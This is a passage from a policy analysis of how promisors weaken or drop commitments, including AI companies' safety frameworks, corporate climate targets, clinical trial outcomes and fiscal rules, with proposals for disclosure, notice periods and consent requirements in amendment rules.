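More recent assessments do comment on changed commitments. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on their safety practices, states that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. Its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". But the index combines 37 indicators in six areas into one overall grade, so readers can't tell from the grade how much the weakening counted. The statement also groups quite different cases, since Anthropic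 had replaced its promise to pause, while OpenAI's rule on halting development was still in force that July.

### Climate targets that disappeared

Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, checked what happened to companies' targets for cutting greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. They used reports that the companies had filed with CDP, an organisation that collects environmental data from businesses. Of 1,041 firms, 633 met their targets and 88 failed. The targets of the other 320 had disappeared, meaning the firms stopped reporting on them before the final year without having met them.

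Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) reports that by 2020, the airline Finnair's financial statements no longer mentioned its 2020 target. The company had set new targets to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and reach net zero by 2045. An assessor who read only the latest targets in 2020 would have found nothing due that year.

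Commitments that disappear pose the same problem for a rate as amended ones, even though many firms published no new wording to replace them. Jiang and colleagues' counts for the United States and the European Union show how much the rate depends on the counting rule.

| | Met | Failed | Disappeared | Disappeared dropped | Counted as kept | Counted as broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All firms | 633 | 88 | 320 | 88% | 92% | 61% |
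| United States | 152 | 16 | 47 | 90% | 93% | 71% |
| European Union | 153 | 14 | 90 | 92% | 95% | 60% |

European firms come out slightly ahead if the assessor drops the disappeared targets or counts them as kept, although a gap of two points could easily be chance. If the assessor counts them as broken, European firms fall 11 points behind. Comparisons between industries also depend on how the assessor counts disappeared targets. Only two energy firms failed, but about 39% of energy firms' targets had disappeared.

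Some of the disappearances were probably harmless. Jiang and colleagues think that some firms quietly dropped a target they expected to miss, while others replaced it with a more ambitious one for a later year. On average, the firms whose targets disappeared cut emissions about as much as those that met their targets, but they were more likely to have been behind schedule in earlier years. The pandemic explains few of the disappearances, since only 15% happened in 2020.

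The researchers could work out what would have happened to the disappeared firms with absolute targets (a cut in total emissions, as opposed to emissions per unit of output), and found that 63% would have missed them. If that share applied to all 320 disappeared firms, about 202 would have missed their targets and 118 would have met them, making the overall rate 72%. Dropping the disappeared firms gives 88%, and counting them all as broken gives 61%. The 72% is a rough estimate, because firms with other kinds of target may have done better or worse, but it is better than the result of any of the three simple rules. An assessor who has the data should make this calculation for amended commitments too.

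The study may also understate how often targets disappeared. A firm that met one 2020 target and dropped another counts as a success, and the sample excludes firms that stopped reporting to CDP altogether. The successes are also self-reported.

Failures attracted little attention. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 failed firms, and only 26 of those reports acknowledged the failure. The media covered three of the failures, all at firms that had admitted them, and none of the disappearances. The researchers worry that the public may punish honest firms more than silent ones, and an assessor who counts only admitted breaches would do the same.

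Firms in countries that required environmental disclosure met their targets less often, mainly because more of their targets disappeared. One possible explanation is that firms under more scrutiny find it less damaging to drop a target than to miss it. If so, pressure not to break commitments leads some promisors to drop them instead. Jiang and colleagues also suggest that firms elsewhere may have reported successes less accurately, so the evidence is inconclusive.

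### Clinical trials and their registered outcomes

Medical researchers have a longer history of checking promises whose wording can change. Before a clinical trial starts, its organisers are supposed to register the outcomes they will measure, such as survival after one year. Otherwise they could measure many things and publish only the results that made the treatment look good. Registries let them update an entry later, and some keep the earlier versions.

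Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked 67 trials published in five leading medical journals over six weeks in 2015. They compared each report with the outcomes specified before the trial began, taken from the trial's protocol or, if there was none, from the registry's archive. They counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the article declared the change, and did not judge whether the reason was good.

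Under this rule, a change counts as a failure only if it was not disclosed. The rule suits trials because reporting guidelines allow declared changes and the main harm comes from misleading readers. It suits safety frameworks less well, because Anthropic's openly announced retreat from its promise to pause would count as correctly reported, however much it harmed the people who had relied on the promise. The rule measures candour, so an assessor can use it alongside the other rates but not in place of them.

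Even with this allowance, 58 of the 67 trials (87%) had at least one discrepancy, although the trials reported 76% of their main outcomes correctly. These figures are consistent because the first counts whole trials and the second counts individual promises. A trial with a dozen outcomes has many chances for an error. Similarly, a company that kept nine of the ten commitments in its framework would score 90% if the assessor counted commitments and 0% if the assessor counted frameworks.

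Holst, Haslberger and colleagues (2023), in *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials*, measured what an assessor misses by looking only at the latest text. They examined the registry histories of trials completed at German university medical centres between 2009 and 2017, and compared a random sample of 292 with the published results. In 172 trials (59%), the main outcomes in the article matched the latest registry entry, but in 41 of those, the organisers had changed the registered main outcomes after the trial began. That left 131 trials (45%) that had kept the same main outcomes throughout.

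Of the 161 trials that had changed a main outcome, two reported the change in the published article. Among all 1,746 trials in the study, 131 changed a main outcome in the registry after the first results were published. An assessor who downloads the registry entry today may therefore be comparing a promisor's conduct with wording that didn't exist at the time.

Most of these changes were minor, such as a different follow-up time, and some made the outcome more specific. Major changes, such as adding or dropping a main outcome, affected 23% of the sampled trials. Registry entries changed more often for industry-sponsored trials (47%) than for others (14%). Holst and colleagues think this could reflect more careful record-keeping. Similarly, a company that publishes every revision may seem to change its commitments more often than one that quietly replaces a file.

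### What to publish

An assessor should publish the original text of each commitment, with its date and a saved copy, because every rate depends on that text. Commitments added later need their own entries, measured against the wording in which they first appeared.

The assessor should also give the numbers kept, broken, weakened and never tested, and then all three rates. For the precise commitments in the first example, the summary could read: "10 kept, 2 broken, 5 weakened first, 3 never tested; 83% kept if we leave out the weakened commitments, 88% if we count them as kept and 59% if we count them as broken." If one promisor ranks above another under all three rules, the ranking doesn't depend on how the assessor treats weakened commitments. If the order changes, as it does for the invented groups and for American and European firms, the assessor should say that the record does not support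 a ranking.

Finally, readers need a list of the changes, coded as weaker or stronger and as announced or not. It should also record what the promisor did by the original deadline. This is an entry for the government that raised its deficit limit:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Original wording | Deficit of no more than 3% of gross domestic product in each calendar year |
| New wording | No more than 4.5% |
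| Date of change | October, five months after a forecast of 4% |
| Direction | Weaker |
| Announced | Yes |
| Result for the year | 4%, within the new limit but above the original one |

A reader who disagrees with the assessor's rule can use the last line to recalculate the rate or to estimate how many of the original promises the promisor would have broken.

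## Writing amendment rules that make weakening visible or costly

Assessors usually have to reconstruct the changes to a commitment from old files. The drafter can instead require the promisor to list every change. Drafters can also make weakening a commitment slow or expensive, or require someone else to agree to it. Companies normally draft their own AI safety frameworks, but governments have started to set some of the rules.

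### What the law requires of AI developers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has applied since January 2026 to "large frontier developers", companies that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and whose group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a safety framework, comply with it and review it at least once a year. If a company makes a "material modification", it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

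The Act does not define "material". Zhu points out that the phrase applies to the framework as a whole, so a company could argue that weakening one commitment out of seventy doesn't qualify. The Act also lets a company publish a change up to 30 days after making it. Suppose a company adopts a weaker text on 1 March, releases a model under it on 8 March and publishes it on 31 March. Until then, outsiders would judge the release against a text that the company no longer considered binding. Arguably, a framework isn't in force under the Act until the company has published it, since the Act requires publication and compliance together, but the Act does not say so expressly.

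Under the Act, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation if a company does not follow its own framework, but there is no penalty for weakening the framework beforehand. The Act lists the subjects a framework must address, but not how strong the protections must be. A company that expects to miss its own standard therefore has a new legal reason to amend it first.

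The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act. Its safety chapter is for developers of models that pose systemic risks. Whenever signatories update their framework, they must include a version number, a date and a changelog describing "how and why" it changed. They must also give the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, unredacted access to the updated framework within five business days of confirming the update.

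Two other parts of the Code may restrain weakening more than the changelog does. Signatories must keep their framework "at least state-of-the-art", which works as a loose non-backsliding clause. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have reached so far. If the AI Office keeps each version of the framework, it can compare the date of a weakening with the company's forecast, which is the timing test used for fiscal rules.

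New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it in 2026 to resemble California's law, and the law firm Davis Polk explains that large developers will have to republish a materially changed framework with a justification. The deadline is again 30 days, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the state's Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules under the Act, so New York could go further than California without a new statute. For example, the department might be able to define a material change or require a list of such changes.

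These duties may not last. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reported in March that the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws, though both laws stand until Congress or the courts act. A company that writes good amendment rules into its own framework would keep them even if the state laws no longer applied.

### Why a justification does not show what changed

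A company can explain why it changed its framework without saying what it changed or in which direction. One example is in the changelog of Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document that the company keeps for its legal duties. In the March 2026 entry, Anthropic says it revised its risk tiers in all four categories "to better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments", but not whether the tiers became easier or harder to reach.

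They can't find out by comparing the texts either. Zhu found that the three earlier versions were no longer on the site that hosts the document. A disclosure rule therefore also needs to require companies to keep old versions public. California requires companies to keep for five years any information they redact from published documents, but it doesn't require them to leave superseded frameworks online.

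Microsoft's change to its review schedule, from every six months to at least every twelve, shows what different kinds of disclosure can offer.

| Form of disclosure | What a reader would learn | What could still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | Microsoft matched its schedule to its legal duties | The old interval, the new one and the direction |
| Marked-up text | "Six" became "twelve" | The reason, and which edits matter |
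| List with directions | Weaker: one review a year instead of two | Any change that the company leaves off the list |

A marked-up text is easy to produce and hard to manipulate, but it gives every edit the same prominence. Anthropic's marked-up version 3.1 contains 15 altered passages, of which six are editorial and nine produce five material changes. Anthropic did not state in any text whether two of those five strengthened or weakened its commitments. After a complete rewrite, a marked-up text is mostly deletions and insertions, so readers have to match the old commitments to the new ones themselves.

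Zhu proposes that the law require developers to list each material change and its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. Zhu also suggests that a marked-up text would satisfy this duty automatically. That seems too generous, since the marked-up text Zhu examined did not state the direction of two changes. It would be better to require both, so that readers can use the marked-up text to find any changes missing from the list.

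Listing every material change would not be much work. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite made 86, and at 50 words each the list would run to 4,300 words, less than a third of the length of the account the company published. But each change needs its own entry. Microsoft and OpenAI each published about one changelog item for every three or four material changes, and readers could not fully identify most of the changes at either company.

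Companies would also be classifying their own changes, and could easily call a weakening a "clarification". One remedy is to list any change that both strengthens and weakens a commitment as a weakening, as Zhu does. Another is to penalize false labels. California already prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. A company that called a looser threshold "stronger" might violate that rule, but one that published a vague justification probably would not.

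### Has the law reduced silence?

Early evidence doesn't show that California's duty has made revisions easier to follow. Zhu took the eight revisions for which companies published an account and compared those made before the duty began on 1 January 2026 with those made after. On the strict measure, the silent revision rate was 60% for the three earlier revisions (92 of 153 material changes) and 67% for the five later ones (160 of 239). On the lenient measure, it rose from 23% to 35%.

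Eight revisions are far too few to show that the law made things worse, or that it had no effect. The two groups also share only two companies, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and Anthropic's strict rate rose while DeepMind's fell.

xAI is in neither group, because Zhu found no account of any of its revisions. The latest, dated 30 June 2026, made 44 material changes. If California's law covers xAI and that revision was a material modification, the company owed the public a justification by 30 July. An assessor should check whether xAI published one somewhere else before recording a breach.

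Disclosure also works only if someone is willing and able to react. Helfer describes a second study of governments that suspended human rights in emergencies. It found that autocratic governments increased their violations during declared emergencies, even of rights that the treaties did not let them suspend, but found no such increase among democracies. Helfer concludes that the clauses allowing suspension "appear to matter least where they are needed most". A company whose customers, staff and regulators take little notice could likewise publish every weakening of its commitments and lose nothing.

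### Notice and delay

Notice gives people time to object or adjust before a weaker text applies. According to a study that Helfer cites, treaties that have to stop members from cheating each other tend to have longer notice periods. Treaties meant to hold governments to their own promises over time tend to have longer initial periods in which members cannot leave. A safety framework has both problems, because the company faces pressure from rivals now and its future leaders may care less about the promise than its current ones. This is a reason to combine a notice period with an initial period in which the company cannot weaken the text.

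The initial period is the riskier of the two, since first versions contain mistakes. Anthropic fell short of its first policy in several small ways within 13 months. Drafters can reduce this risk by exempting corrections that leave an obligation as strong as before, and by letting stronger terms apply immediately. Notice can also help attackers if it tells them when a safeguard will end. In that case, a company could publish the direction and date of the change and give the details only to a regulator.

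A delay prevents avoidance only if it is longer than the promisor's advance warning of a breach. If the American deficit law had required every increase in a limit to wait twelve months, the amendment Reagan signed on 29 September 1987 would have taken effect on 29 September 1988. The old $108 billion limit would have governed fiscal 1988, but the new limit would have applied to fiscal 1989, which began two days later. Canada gave a full year's notice before it left the Kyoto Protocol, and still left in time to avoid a breach because it had known for years that it would miss its target.

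A long delay can also lock a promisor into a rule that has become dangerous, so the delay needs an exception for emergencies. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, drafters of the EU Code said they wanted immediate emergency updates to be possible only in very rare and exceptional cases. It would be sensible for these updates to expire, so that the old wording returns unless the promisor completes the normal procedure.

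All these protections must apply to the amendment clause itself. Otherwise a company can delete its 90-day notice period and weaken its thresholds on the same day. This is a practical concern, since Anthropic has already dropped its promise to publish each new version before it takes effect. The problem is harder for a legislature, because it can usually repeal a required delay along with the limit that the delay protects.

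### Models already in training

Drafters can keep the old text in force for whatever the promisor started under it, instead of delaying the change for a fixed time. Investment treaties often do this for existing investments. If a safety framework did this, a model whose training began before the company announced a weaker rule would stay under the stricter one.

American consumer protection has a similar principle. The US Federal Trade Commission, which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, has warned companies that it may be unlawful to loosen their terms quietly and apply the new terms to data they have already collected. Customers gave their data under the old terms and cannot take it back. A company that wants looser terms can ask those customers for permission, or apply the new terms only to data it collects later.

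The comparison with AI models is imperfect because members of the public don't hand anything over when a company starts training a model, and a safety framework is not a contract with its users. But in both cases the promisor takes an irreversible step while the stricter promise is public, then relies on a weaker one. Someone who trusted the old safeguards and so didn't object to the training run has lost the chance to object.

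This option is the hardest for a company to administer. Staff might have to apply three versions of a framework to three models at once, and assessors would have to know which version applied to each model. The framework also has to define when a model counts as a new one. If every round of further training produced a new model, a company could escape the old rule by training the same model for another week. California counts the computing power used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as part of the model's training, which is a useful starting point.

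The rule should cover only amendments that weaken the company's framework. If the company strengthens it while a model is in training, the stronger text should apply to that model.

### Consent and compensation

Requiring outside consent is the only option here that can stop a weakening. The public cannot meet to give consent, so a framework would have to name a substitute, such as a regulator, an independent panel or a trust. The EU Code gives the AI Office access to each update, but its update rules don't require the Office's approval. Anthropic could give its trust, which now has an advisory role, a vote on weaker versions of the policy.

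A panel with a veto may lack the expertise to judge a technical change, or its members may depend on the company for their appointments. It may also refuse a reasonable correction because nobody blames a panel for leaving a safeguard in place. The company may then break the old rule if it thinks the rule is unworkable. A weaker form of veto lets the company proceed over the panel's objection if it publishes the objection alongside the new text. This does not prevent the weakening, but it gives outsiders an informed opinion that the company did not write.

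Compensation works best when it is clear who lost and how much, as in trade when a country raises a bound tariff. But a safety framework protects people who may never know they were protected. A company that weakens its framework could instead offer a substitute safeguard, and an outside reviewer could judge whether it protects people as well as the old one. The company could also pay a fixed sum into a fund for independent testing of its models, which would discourage casual rewriting even if the people who lost protection received nothing.

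A fixed payment is easy to verify, but developers can come to treat it as a fee for permission to weaken the commitment. A payment of $5 million might deter a small developer but mean almost nothing to one with revenue in the tens of billions. A drafter could instead set the payment as a share of revenue, but the largest companies would then have the most reason to refuse to sign.

### How difficult should amendment be?

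As with escape clauses in Rosendorff and Milner's trade model, an amendment clause works only if three costs fall in this order:

complying in an ordinary year < amending < breaching

Breaking a promise can become cheaper than amending it when the breach is likely to stay hidden. Suppose that in a hard year, keeping a promise would cost a developer $50 million, amending it $30 million, and an exposed breach $40 million. If outsiders detect only half of all breaches, a breach costs $20 million on average, $10 million less than amending.

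The amendment clause doesn't control how often outsiders detect a breach or what happens when they do. California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, which a company with revenue of $500 million, the smallest the law covers, takes in about every 18 hours. The damage to its reputation might be far greater, but only if somebody discovers the violation. If a company adopts a strict veto but is the only one that tests its models and decides whether it has complied, it may end up with fewer amendments and more hidden breaches.

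Marked-up texts, lists of changes and public archives take little effort, so drafters can require them for every revision without pushing anyone towards a breach. Delays before a change takes effect, keeping the old rules for existing models, and requiring outside consent are better reserved for weakenings, and they need to be paired with outside checks on compliance. If the promisor keeps lowering its obligations just before they bind, the amendment clause is too easy to use. If outsiders keep finding violations of rules that the promisor never tried to amend, the clause may be too hard to use, or the promisor may not expect a breach to have any consequences for it.
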